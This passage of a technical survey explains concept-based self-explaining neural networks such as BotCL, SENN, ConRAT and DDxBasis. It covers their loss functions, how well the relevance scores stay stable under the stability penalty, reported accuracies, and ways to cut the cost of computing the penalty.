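J = σ(t̂ᵀt̂′) if y = y′, and J = 1 − σ(t̂ᵀt̂′) otherwise

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The pair adds −α log J to the loss, and the weight α compensates for class imbalance.

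Suppose a model with three concepts gives one image the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and another (0.8, 0.2, 0.9). Rescaling turns these into (0.8, −0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the two rescaled values for each concept gives 0.48 all three times, so the products add up to 1.44, and σ(1.44) is 0.81. With α = 1, the loss is −ln 0.81 = 0.21 if the images show the same class and −ln 0.19 = 1.65 if they don't. If the classes differ, training has to make the activations less alike. For example, raising the second image's activation for concept 2 from 0.2 to 0.9 would lower the loss from 1.65 to 0.87.

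Wang and colleagues call this self-supervision, a term that usually means training without labels, but the contrastive loss uses the same task labels as the classification loss to identify which images share a class. It also constrains the whole pattern of activations by requiring images of one class to have the same concepts, whereas the classification loss only requires the weighted sum to favour the right class. This extra requirement can be wrong, for example when a bird has turned its head out of view. A head concept should then be off, but the contrastive loss pushes it towards the value it has in other photographs of the species.

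The loss also gives less guidance as the number of classes grows. If a concept is either on or off for a whole class, it separates the most pairs of classes when it is on for half of the classes. With 10 classes and 20 concepts, two classes can differ on at most 11.1 concepts on average, and the average loss for pairs from different classes can fall to about 0.10. With 200 classes and 50 concepts, they can differ on at most 25.1 concepts on average, just over half, and the loss cannot fall below about 0.58, compared with 0.69 for two classes that differ on exactly half. Taken alone, the loss favours concepts that are on for about half of the classes, although few parts of a bird are that common.

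### Keeping a concept to one visual pattern

Nothing in the contrastive loss stops a concept from attending to beaks in one image and feet in another. BotCL therefore computes a concept feature, v_κ = F a_κ, which summarises what the image looks like where the concept is. Two further losses compare these features by cosine similarity (sim):

l_con = −(1/k) Σ_κ Σ sim(v_κ, v′_κ) / (|H_κ|(|H_κ| − 1))

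l_dis = Σ sim(v̄_κ, v̄_κ′) / (k(k − 1))

H_κ contains the concept features from the images in a batch where the activation of κ is above its batch average, and v̄_κ combines those features. The consistency loss l_con is low when a concept picks out similar-looking things in different images. The distinctiveness loss l_dis is low when different concepts pick out different things, so two concepts for beaks would raise it. The classifier never receives the concept features, which are used only for training.

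The last term pushes activations towards 0 or 1:

l_qua = (1/(k|B|)) Σ ‖|t̂| − 1‖²

Here |B| is the number of images in the batch. An activation of 0.5 gives t̂ = 0 and a penalty of 1, while an activation of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.04. By default, training minimises

L = l_cls + 0.1 l_R + 0.01 l_con + 0.05 l_dis + 0.1 l_qua

where l_cls is the classification loss and l_R is either the contrastive loss or a reconstruction loss.

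### BotCL's accuracy and the effect of each loss

Wang and colleagues used 50 concepts for photographs, 20 for MNIST and 15 for a synthetic dataset. In the synthetic dataset, combinations of five shapes determine the labels, and ten other shapes are distractions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its ImageNet column covers only the first 200 classes.

| Model | CUB-200 | ImageNet | MNIST | Synthetic shapes |
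|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 73.1 | 78.6 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| SENN | 64.2 | 67.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5 | 75.2 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 69.3 | 72.0 | 98.3 | 78.5 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0 | 79.5 | 98.0 | 99.8 |

The contrastive version slightly beats the plain network on both sets of photographs. The reconstruction version does well only on MNIST, where strokes appear in predictable places. On the synthetic shapes it falls to 78.5%, probably because BotCL's decoder gets only values close to 0 or 1, which can record that a shape is present but little about its position. SENN also has a decoder but reaches 98.4%, so the decoder alone can't be the cause. SENN's activations can take any value, and its relevance network also sees the image directly.

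Wang and colleagues tested BotCL with increasing numbers of classes by training it on the first n classes of each set of photographs. It performed about as well as the plain network below 200 classes and worse beyond that. Fifty on/off concepts allow about 10¹⁵ different patterns, so a shortage of patterns doesn't explain the drop. Weaker guidance from the contrastive loss may contribute, but they did not test this.

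Others have not always matched these results. De Santis and colleagues found that BotCL and similar models were much less accurate than an ordinary network when they had only a few concepts. Keeping the backbone fixed may also lower accuracy. When Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) retrained BotCL this way on medical images in *DDxBasis*, it did worse than a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the backbone's output. They had to train the whole backbone, as Wang and colleagues do, to get good accuracy. BotCL is probably a poor choice for anyone who wants to leave a pretrained network unchanged.

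Wang and colleagues also varied one setting at a time:

- **Number of concepts.** On the synthetic shapes, accuracy was 83.5% with 5 concepts and 99.8% with 15.
- **Push towards 0 or 1.** Accuracy fell as they increased the weight of l_qua. A concept that covers a larger area has a higher activation, and the classifier can use this information unless training forces all activations to 0 or 1.
- **Contrastive loss.** It nearly always improved accuracy. The gain was large on the birds and the synthetic shapes but smaller on ImageNet, possibly because ImageNet has more training images.
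- **Consistency and distinctiveness.** These losses made hardly any difference to accuracy on photographs, and training failed when their weights were large.

They conclude that quite different sets of concepts may classify equally well. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the last two losses work as intended.

The contrastive version has no decoder to show what a concept contributes, so Wang and colleagues switch a concept off and search for the images whose remaining activations are most similar. For a yellow-headed blackbird, switching off the head concept returned more birds with black heads. Switching off a concept for feet left the results unchanged, since photographs of most species show feet.

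### Comparing an image with an altered copy

A model can also learn concepts by comparing an image with an altered copy. The choice of alteration determines which changes to the image should not affect the concepts.

Sky, buildings and road surface cover most of a typical street photograph, so a concept can easily respond to them instead of to a traffic light. In *C-SENN*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) tried to prevent this with Contrastive SENN. They used BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes labelled with the actions open to the driver: go forward, stop, turn right or turn left. The original SENN could not run on this dataset because its decoder is large and its stability penalty needs derivatives for every pixel. Their earlier model, M-SENN, avoided both problems by calculating derivatives for the backbone's features instead of for pixels, and by replacing the decoder with a small network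 trained to detect whether a set of activations and a set of features come from the same image. But M-SENN's concepts were still hard to interpret.

Contrastive SENN uses an object detector to draw boxes around cars, traffic lights and other objects, and fills everything outside the boxes (plus a small margin) with random noise. It then compares activations before and after:

L_BT = Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ Rⱼₖ²

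Rⱼₖ is the cosine similarity, across images, between concept j's activations on the originals and concept k's on the masked copies. If a concept responds to the sky, its activations change when noise replaces the sky. If its Rⱼⱼ is 0.3, it adds 0.49 to the loss, while a traffic-light concept with an Rⱼⱼ of 0.95 adds only 0.0025. The second sum keeps concepts from duplicating each other. As in BotCL, another loss uses the task labels to make activations more similar for images with the same label.

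The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's predictions of an action that are correct with the share of the action's true cases that the model finds. Only the concept bottleneck model learned from the dataset's 21 human concept labels.

| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.367 |
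| M-SENN | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| Contrastive SENN | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.618 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |

The improvement over M-SENN is clear. The 0.008 lead over the concept bottleneck model is too small to mean much, especially since Sawada and Nakamura report only one result per model and action.

It is less certain that the concepts now ignore the background, since the only evidence is heat maps for a few images. One concept responds to traffic signals, while others respond to the right-hand side of objects or to the point where objects meet the ground. Some still cover the whole view when the road is clear. The concepts correlate little with the 21 human labels, and a single concept often spans several objects. The model also receives the unmasked image in normal use, so the loss discourages attention to the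 background but does not prevent it. If the detector draws no boxes around lane markings, the noise also hides these markings, which a driver needs.

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, object that an approach built on such a detector suits only driving data. They also find BotCL's comparison of images by class very crude. They instead alter images in general-purpose ways, such as cropping them or changing their colours. A loss that needs no labels then trains the model to give two altered versions of the same image more similar concepts than versions of different images.

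Their aim is to learn concepts that hold across domains, for example in both paintings and photographs of the same objects. The model trains on many images from a source domain and a few from a target domain. For each class c, it keeps an average set of activations from both:

C_c = μ · (average for source images) + (1 − μ) · (average for target images)

A further loss pulls each image's activations towards its class average, and another encourages similar activations for images that share a class and domain. So the model as a whole still relies on task labels.

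Sinha and colleagues keep SENN's decoder and relevance network but add a "selection" network that predicts the class from the activations alone. The final prediction combines the two routes, weighted 50 to 50 for digits and 80 to 20 for photographs and drawings of objects. The relevance scores therefore explain only part of each prediction.

With artworks as the source and clip art as the target, their model classified 58.7% of clip-art images correctly, against 52.5% for SENN and 53.1% for BotCL. The class averages raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.2%, and the altered copies raised it to 58.7%. The comparison with SENN needs some caution, because SENN's reported accuracy matches an ordinary network's to the decimal in 9 of this dataset's 12 pairings. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match that often.

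Rotation can also serve the opposite purpose, which is to make the concept activations change when the image turns. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, rotate an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train a small classifier to recover the angle from the concepts. The idea is that a network must learn something about the structure of objects to determine which way up they are.

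Their main change, however, is to remove SENN's relevance network. An ordinary network predicts the class. A single layer on top of its features produces the concepts, and another single layer predicts the class from them. A decoder rebuilds the image, and a "fidelity" loss penalizes differences between the two predictions. Training takes about 60% of the memory and time that SENN needs.

The explanation now comes from a different route than the prediction. On ImageNet, the two agree for only 90.2% of images, so for almost one image in ten the concepts point to a class that the model did not predict. The accuracy of the concept route is the fairer figure to compare with SENN:

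| Dataset | SENN | Ordinary network (makes the prediction) | Concepts alone | Concepts alone, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet | 58.6 | 65.1 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 76.4 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| CUB-200 | 58.8 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 61.8 |

The concepts still outperform SENN, but on ImageNet by one or two points instead of more than six. Rotation adds half a point or less. Sarkar and colleagues found that when they used 10 concepts for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, each concept matched a single class, so an explanation did little more than restate the prediction. On ImageNet, they used 100 concepts for 1,000 classes, so classes had to share concepts, and one concept covered the faces of tigers, cheetahs and domestic cats. Using fewer concepts than classes is a simple way to discourage concepts that match only one class.

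### Locating concepts in text

A text model can tie a concept to a place more strictly than BotCL does, because it can delete all the other words before it makes a prediction. ConRAT, which Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, developed for reviews, selects one passage for each concept. One part of the model reads the whole review and chooses where each passage starts, and every passage has the same fixed length of ℓ words. A second part decides whether the review mentions each concept at all (s_k = 1 or 0). A third part reads each passage separately and computes class scores P_k from it. The prediction comes from the sum

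Σ_k α_k P_k s_k

where α_k is a fixed weight for concept k.

Two losses encourage the passages to differ. If each row of M marks the words of one passage, the overlap loss is ‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖², where I is the identity matrix. Each off-diagonal entry of MMᵀ counts the words that two passages share, so two passages with four words in common add 4² + 4² = 32 to the loss. The other loss penalizes cosine similarity between the passages' representations, because passages with different words can still have the same meaning.

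Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on 50,000 beer reviews, labeled only by whether the overall rating was good or bad. They checked whether the passages it selected matched human annotations of five aspects: appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. The older methods select a single passage, so the researchers trained them separately on the ratings for each aspect. With 20-word passages, ConRAT reached an average F1 of 44.9 for matching the annotated words, against 34.8 for InvRAT, one of the strongest older methods. With 10-word passages, the scores were closer, at 28.0 and 25.5. The researchers paired ConRAT's concepts with the aspects by hand, which helps its score somewhat. But in a separate test, people who saw only the selected passage correctly guessed the aspect and the sentiment most often when ConRAT had selected it.

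ConRAT's reported accuracy of 91.4% partly depends on a teacher, an ordinary network that reads the whole review and whose outputs ConRAT learns to imitate. In a version with five concepts of ten words, removing the teacher lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 86.5% but did not change the match with human annotations, measured by F1. Removing the overlap loss raised accuracy to 91.1% but lowered F1 from 26.9 to 18.4. Tuning this model for accuracy alone would therefore favor removing the overlap loss, even though that loss makes the concepts useful.

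The number of concepts matters here too. Antognini and Faltings train extra concepts and keep the five that overlap least. With 20-word passages, F1 was 41.4 when they started from 5 concepts, 44.9 from 10 and 32.8 from 20. Reviews average 184 words, so 20 passages of 20 words must overlap.

ECO-Concept, introduced in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), removes the fixed length. It adapts BotCL's attention maps to words and makes the concepts compete, so that each word belongs mainly to a few of them. The model uses slightly modified versions of BotCL's consistency and distinctiveness losses and adds a check by language models during training. GPT-4o reads the ten texts with the highest attention for a concept and describes what they have in common. GPT-4o-mini then uses only this description to highlight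 matching words in other texts. A new loss measures the difference between these highlights and the concept's actual attention, giving more weight to the concepts that matter most for the predictions. If GPT-4o finds no common meaning, the loss pushes the concept's attention towards zero.

On seven datasets, ECO-Concept matched or slightly beat RoBERTa, the ordinary language model it builds on. Sun and colleagues also measured whether its concepts had clear meanings, which BotCL's accuracy tests could not show. They used a dataset of scientific citations and a version of the model without the language-model check. Removing the consistency loss barely changed accuracy (86.0% to 85.8%) but cut the share of concepts with a clear meaning from 55% to 25%. Without the distinctiveness loss, the share fell to 15%. A language model judged the meanings, and one is also used to train ECO-Concept, but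 tests with people support the result. People found the odd one out among four texts 70–90% of the time with ECO-Concept, depending on the dataset, compared with 35–75% for ProtoTEx, an older self-explaining model.

ECO-Concept still uses a fixed number of concepts (20), and Sun and colleagues know of no good way to adjust that number during training. The more recent *AnyBottle* addresses this by ordering its concepts so that the list can be cut short at any point. It works on text as well as images.

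### Locating concepts at every layer

The image models described so far extract concepts from the output of a single layer, usually the last. DDxBasis extracts them from all 12 layers of a frozen image network, with 12 concepts per layer. The concepts at each layer compete for every patch. Each concept records the average appearance of its region. It also records how features vary together within the region, which preserves texture such as the pattern inside a cell nucleus. The model turns this information into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept and multiplies it by a fixed, non-negative weight for each class. The class score is the sum of these products over all 144 concepts, plus a constant.

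DDxBasis also has a decoder, but it rebuilds the network's features instead of pixels. Another training term penalises any concept that serves only one class.

Huang and colleagues tested the model on five medical datasets. The table gives the average accuracy per class in per cent, except for chest X-rays, where it shows how well the model ranks images with a finding above those without it.

| Dataset | Linear probe | BotCL (backbone retrained) | DDxBasis, one layer | DDxBasis, all layers |
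|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 71.1 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| Stained blood cells | 96.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Unstained blood cells | 62.5 | 77.3 | 73.3 | 78.6 |
| Bone marrow cells | 59.4 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 80.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 75.2 | 75.3 | 80.2 | 81.3 |

On skin lesions, DDxBasis does about as well as BotCL when it uses one layer, and using the other layers as well adds six points. DDxBasis does better on all five datasets, even without retraining the backbone.

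An explanation with 144 concepts is too long to read, so DDxBasis organizes the concepts into four to six axes. Each axis contrasts two groups of concepts that tend to favour different diagnoses. DDxBasis divides each concept's contribution among the axes in shares that add up to 1, so the class scores stay exactly the same. One to three axes typically account for 80% of the evidence for a diagnosis over its rival, while it would take 15 to 27 individual concepts to account for the same amount.

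Because the concepts compete for every patch, the background gets concepts too. Contrastive SENN is designed to prevent this, while DDxBasis uses it to find misleading cues. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training images and on 5% of the other lesions. When they moved the dots to other lesions in the test images, accuracy fell by 25 points. Although the dot was small and clearly visible, its evidence was spread over 12 of the 144 concepts, and a different 12 each time they trained the model. After sorting, one side of a single axis held 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and removing that axis raised accuracy on the altered images from 58.1% to 78.0%.

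## Computing relevance for each input and keeping it stable

BotCL and DDxBasis give each concept the same weights for every image. SENN uses a second network, the relevance network, to compute new weights for each input. This lets a concept count more in some images than in others, but the model can also use the weights to classify without relying on the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added the stability penalty to prevent this.

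### What the relevance network computes

The relevance network θ takes the original input x and returns k scores for each class. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give it more capacity than the encoder because they want the model to stay accurate even when h(x) = x. In that case the encoder returns the input unchanged, so everything beyond a linear model has to come from θ.

Some builders let the two networks share most of their layers. In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues train a model to detect malware in the firmware of connected devices. One convolutional network feeds both a layer with 8 concepts and a layer with 24 relevance scores, 8 for each of three classes. Georgiades and colleagues set the weight of the stability penalty to zero, so training rewards only correct answers.

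### What happens without a constraint

*Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) describes a model that is almost a SENN with h(x) = x. A large network reads a row of a table and outputs the coefficients of a linear model for that row, including an intercept (a constant term). The model has no stability penalty, but according to the paper, the network still learns to produce similar linear models for neighbouring rows.

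Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) found in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* that the coefficients can be badly wrong. Their example is y = x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4), the correct coefficients of 1 and 3 give 14, but so do 7 and 0. The original model penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which Hammer and colleagues say makes the problem worse. In this example, the penalty would favour 0 and 3.5, which also give 14, over the correct coefficients, because they sum to 3.5 instead of 4. It would not favour 7 and 0, which sum to 7.

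They then trained the model on 2,000 points from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with a little noise. The table shows the coefficients at one test point, where x₁ = −0.095 and x₂ = −0.333. The last column is for a version with their own penalty, which serves the same purpose as SENN's.

| | True value | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
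| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on all test points | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Without the penalty, the intercept supplies nearly the whole prediction, so the explanation implies that neither feature matters. Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the versions with and without the penalty predict about equally well.

### Deriving the stability penalty

SENN's definition requires that, close to any input, the relevance scores change by at most L times the change in the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call such scores "locally difference bounded" by h. The bound uses changes in the concepts rather than the pixels because the model is supposed to be linear in the concepts. They considered using one L for all inputs, but decided this could be too strict for real data, which tend to fill the input space very unevenly.

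A training procedure cannot check this condition for every pair of nearby inputs. They therefore look for a quantity that the software can compute at a single input. Suppose first that the relevance scores are constants. The class score is then θ₁h₁(x) + … + θₖhₖ(x), and raising concept i by a small amount raises the score by θᵢ times that amount. By the chain rule, the effect of an input number on the score is its effect on each concept, times that concept's effect on the score, added up over the concepts:

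∇ₓf(x) = θᵀJ_h(x)

J_h is the Jacobian of the concept encoder. In a real SENN, the relevance scores also change with x, so the two sides differ. The stability penalty L_θ is the size of that difference. With several classes, the same calculation applies to each class score.

### Relevance can still change when the changes cancel

The product rule gives a simpler form of the penalty. Each contribution θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) can change because the concept changes or because its relevance changes, so

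∇ₓf(x) = θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) + h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)

where J_θ is the Jacobian of the relevance network. Subtracting the first term leaves

L_θ = ‖h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)‖

The penalty therefore depends on changes in relevance only through their sum, with each change multiplied by its concept's activation. Suppose two concepts have activations of 0.9 and 0.6, and a small change in the input raises the first relevance score by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.03. The effects on the class score are +0.018 and −0.018, which cancel, so the change adds nothing to the penalty even though the explanation is different.

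Such changes can be large. Take a model with a single input number x, two identical concepts and rapidly varying relevance scores:

h(x) = (x, x)

θ(x) = (2 + sin 50x, 1 − sin 50x)

The sine terms cancel in the sum, so f(x) = 3x. The gradient of f is 3, and θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) is also 3, because both concepts rise at the same rate as x and the two relevance scores always add up to 3. The penalty is zero at every input. The explanation, however, changes as follows:

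| x | Relevance of concept 1 | Relevance of concept 2 | Contributions | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 2 | 1 | 2.01 and 1.01 | 3.02 |
| 1.037 | 3 | 0 | 3.11 and 0 | 3.11 |
| 1.100 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 and 2.20 | 3.30 |

A shift of about 0.03 makes the second concept irrelevant, and a further shift of about 0.06 makes it twice as relevant as the first. The model even satisfies the formal definition, with L = 50. Replacing 50 with 5,000 would make the relevance scores change a hundred times faster, and the penalty would still be zero. A low penalty therefore doesn't prove that the explanations are stable.

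### How distinct concepts help

The trick works because the two concepts are copies of each other, so the model can move relevance between them without changing its output. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the same problem in models that add up one term per input feature. Training compares only the sum with the correct answer, so different sets of terms can fit equally well. In one of their tests, replacing a feature that directly affected the answer with a closely related one raised the typical error only from 0.528 to 0.539.

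Now suppose the concepts are two separate input numbers, h(x) = (x₁, x₂), and the model computes f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂. The penalty is then the distance between θ(x) and (2, 1), so it is zero only if the relevance scores are 2 and 1. At the point (1, 1), scores of 3 and 0 would give the same output but a penalty of 1.41. More generally, if no concept's gradient is a weighted sum of the others' gradients, only one set of relevance scores gives a zero penalty for a given function.

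When concepts differ only slightly, little prevents relevance from shifting between them. If the second concept is x₁ + 0.01x₂, moving the relevance from (2, 1) to about (3, 0) in the same way incurs a penalty of only 0.014. Losses that make concepts distinct, such as BotCL's distinctiveness loss, can therefore matter for relevance scores as well as for the concepts.

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) uses a penalty that reduces the correlation between the terms of an additive model. In a SENN, those terms would be the contributions. But Zhang and colleagues point out that when two features are identical, such a model arbitrarily drops one of them. The explanation may then stay the same from one input to the next, but it could change if the model is retrained.

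Even fully distinct concepts don't guarantee stable relevance. With h(x) = (x₁, x₂) and f(x) = |x₁ − x₂|, the correct relevance scores are (1, −1) where x₁ is larger and (−1, 1) where x₂ is larger. The penalty is zero on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, and training data will hardly ever fall exactly on it, yet a tiny step across the line reverses both scores. The scores should change there because the function responds differently on the two sides, so this model is faithful at almost every point but not stable near the line.

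### Other ways to restrain relevance

Hammer and colleagues did not use the gradient in their own penalty. They argue that the gradient of a neural network can reflect tiny, noisy fluctuations instead of the broader trend, and that it is expensive to train with. Their method, local fidelity regularization, compares points a measurable distance apart:

1. For a training input x, choose a random neighbour x′ of the same class (or with a similar target value).
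2. Create a new point x̃ at a random position on the line between x and x′.
3. Predict the output at x̃ with the relevance scores from x, and compare this with the model's actual output at x̃.
4. Repeat this for K new points and average the squared differences.

In SENN's notation, the difference at each point is

f(x̃) − θ(x)ᵀh(x̃) = h(x̃)ᵀ(θ(x̃) − θ(x))

For f(x) = |x₁ − x₂|, this works better than the gradient. At (1, 0.9) the relevance scores are (1, −1). Using these scores at (0.9, 1) gives −0.1 instead of 0.1, a squared difference of 0.04. But with two identical concepts the difference is still zero, because the changes in relevance cancel too.

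Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, penalise changes in relevance directly. Their SENN forecasts several variables from their past values, and its relevance scores show which variables help to predict which others. In place of the gradient penalty, they use the average of

‖θ at time t+1 − θ at time t‖²

A step from (2, 1) to (3, 0) would add 1² + 1² = 2 to this average, even if the output didn't change. If the penalty is zero, the relevance scores are the same at every time step in the training data, and the model becomes an ordinary linear forecaster. The direct penalty therefore also discourages changes in relevance that are needed to fit the data. Photographs have no natural order in time, but a builder could compare the scores for an image with those for a slightly altered copy.

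*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists further constraints on input-dependent coefficients. For example, attention-based models require the coefficients to be non-negative and add up to 1. This limits their size but not how fast they change. In the sine example, dividing both relevance scores by 3 would satisfy the requirement, but they would vary just as erratically relative to their size.

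### Accuracy in 2018 and the reviewers' objections

On MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola got 99.11% of test images right without the stability penalty and 98.7% at λ = 1, the strongest setting they report. This drop of only 0.4 points means almost 50% more errors. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, SENN got 82.02% right and logistic regression got 78.54%. Both scores are fairly low because some people in the data have identical records but different labels, even after the researchers removed records that disagreed with a large majority of otherwise identical ones.

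On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found an overall trade-off between accuracy and stability, but accuracy often rose when they added the penalty. They suggest that the penalty keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. The four students who rebuilt SENN lost considerably more accuracy as they strengthened the penalty, according to *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*.

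Some of these figures were missing when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola submitted their paper to the machine-learning conference NIPS. They reported only that the error on MNIST was below 3% and that results on a group of smaller datasets were competitive. All three reviewers asked for better evidence of accuracy. One called the intuition brilliant but doubted that the model could match the best networks, and expected the reconstruction loss to cause more trouble than the relevance network. Another noted that an error of 3% is not competitive on MNIST. The third asked for results on a harder image dataset, such as CIFAR-10.

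The final paper gave exact accuracies for MNIST and added CIFAR-10, where SENN reached 78.56%. These results met the request for numbers but did not show that SENN could compete with ordinary networks on photographs. In Sarkar and colleagues' later comparison on CIFAR-10, SENN was about seven points behind.

The second reviewer, who recommended rejection, also objected that using a neural network to compute the relevance scores "just moves the uninterpretability". Better benchmarks could not answer this, and the final paper still used a neural network for θ. The reviewer is right that the calculation is opaque, but the resulting score can still have a clear meaning. If the penalty is near zero and the concepts are distinct, a score of 2.0 means that a small increase in the concept raises the class score by twice that amount. Without the penalty, or with duplicated concepts, the score has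 no such meaning and the objection applies in full.

The other objection was that the bound on θ makes the model interpretable only very close to the current input, whereas people want to compare that input with the rest of the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports part of this by proving that gradient explanations are informative about a function if they are known to be stable within some distance of the input. Otherwise, they are uninformative even about functions with bounded gradients, since the function could bend immediately beyond the point. A SENN explanation is therefore more useful if it comes with the distance over which its relevance scores stay roughly constant, which the builder has to measure because the stability penalty does not supply it. Even if this distance is large, the explanation does not show how the model treats a very different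 input.

### Reducing the cost of the penalty

For MNIST with 20 concepts, the Jacobian of the encoder has 15,680 entries per image. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and 112 concepts, it has 16.9 million entries, which take up about 67 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. A batch of 64 photographs would need 4.3 gigabytes for the Jacobians alone. Koh and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train a SENN on photographs of birds.

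The stability penalty also makes training slower. Training normally uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how each adjustable value affects the loss. The penalty already contains a gradient, so training needs the gradient of a gradient, which software computes by double backpropagation. For a penalty on the gradient of every class score, *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) counts 2L − 1 + C(3L − 1) main operations, where L is the number of layers and C the number of classes. With five layers and ten classes, that is 149 operations, compared with 9 without the penalty.

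The simplified form of SENN's penalty avoids storing either of the large Jacobian matrices. For one class, h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x) is the gradient of the weighted sum Σ hᵢθᵢ(x) with the activations hᵢ treated as constants, so one backward pass through the relevance network computes it. Training still needs double backpropagation, and the number of passes still grows with the number of classes.

Random numbers can keep the number of gradients from growing with the number of classes. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) estimates the size of a Jacobian from random combinations of the network's outputs, and finds that even one combination per step gives almost the same result as exact calculation. For SENN, a builder would multiply each class's weighted sum by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, add up the results and take a single gradient. The squared length of that gradient equals,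 on average, the sum of the squared penalties for all classes.

It is also possible to avoid the gradient of a gradient altogether. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) estimates the size of a Jacobian by adding a little random noise ε to the input and measuring how much the output changes. Applied to SENN's penalty, this gives

L_θ² ≈ average of (h(x)ᵀ(θ(x + ε) − θ(x)))² / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This only requires running the relevance network again on the noisy input. It is very similar to the penalty of Hammer and colleagues, except that they choose new points between real examples instead of adding noise. All of these shortcuts leave the problem of cancelling changes unsolved, because they estimate the same combination of relevance changes or one very close to it.

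### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The right value of λ depends on the data and the implementation. For example, rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 makes every gradient with respect to a pixel 255 times smaller, so λ needs to be 255 times larger for the same effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw visibly steadier explanations on MNIST at λ = 2 × 10⁻⁴, but that is only a starting point for other datasets.

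Hammer and colleagues suggest a scoring rule. For each strength a, they measure accuracy D on a scale from 0 to 1, and infidelity I(a), which is the average of their penalty on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings). They then choose the strength with the highest score:

S = αD + (1 − α) · I(0) / (I(a) + I(0))

The fraction is 0.5 when the penalty has no effect and approaches 1 as infidelity approaches zero. With α = 0.5, accuracy and fidelity count equally. Reducing infidelity to a fiftieth of its original value gives a fraction of 0.98, and reducing it to a hundredth gives 0.99. Beyond that point, the rule mostly favours accuracy, which is sensible as long as the remaining infidelity is small enough in absolute terms.

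They tested the rule on seven tabular datasets, measuring accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.808 to 0.818, but plain logistic regression averaged 0.820, so the input-dependent coefficients brought no overall gain on these datasets. The rule was also unreliable at choosing the penalty strength on the two datasets with the most features. It chose 20 for both, although 0.5 would have done noticeably better on the test data. On the larger of the two, which has 1,636 features, AUROC was 0.752 with the penalty and 0.787 without it. Hammer and colleagues suggest averaging over several random seeds to make the choice more reliable.

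For a SENN with learned concepts, the builder should also measure changes in relevance directly. Infidelity can be zero even when the relevance scores swing between duplicate concepts, so choosing a model by infidelity alone could select one with this problem. A simple procedure is to train with λ = 0 and several larger values, using a few seeds for each, and record validation accuracy and the average of ‖θ(x) − θ(x̃)‖ over pairs of nearby inputs. If the penalty falls as λ rises but this average does not, the concepts probably overlap, and separating them is likely to help more than raising λ further.

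## Replacing relevance scores with a few fixed weights per class

If a model's relevance scores θ are the same for every input, J_θ is zero. SENN's condition on relevance then holds with L = 0, and the stability penalty is always zero, so the model doesn't need it. BotCL's linear classifier already uses fixed weights, but with 50 concepts and 200 bird species it has 10,000 of them, which is too many to read. Researchers at Leibniz University Hannover have developed a series of models that keep only about five weights per class, most of which also make the weights equal in size. For the birds, this leaves 1,000 nonzero weights, so a person can describe how the model recognises a species with a short list of concepts.

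A SENN explains one prediction at a time, because another image of the same class may get different relevance scores. A fixed list of weights for each class applies to every image, so someone can inspect the lists before the model goes into use and compare two classes by comparing their lists. Researchers call this a global explanation, and they call an explanation of a single prediction local.

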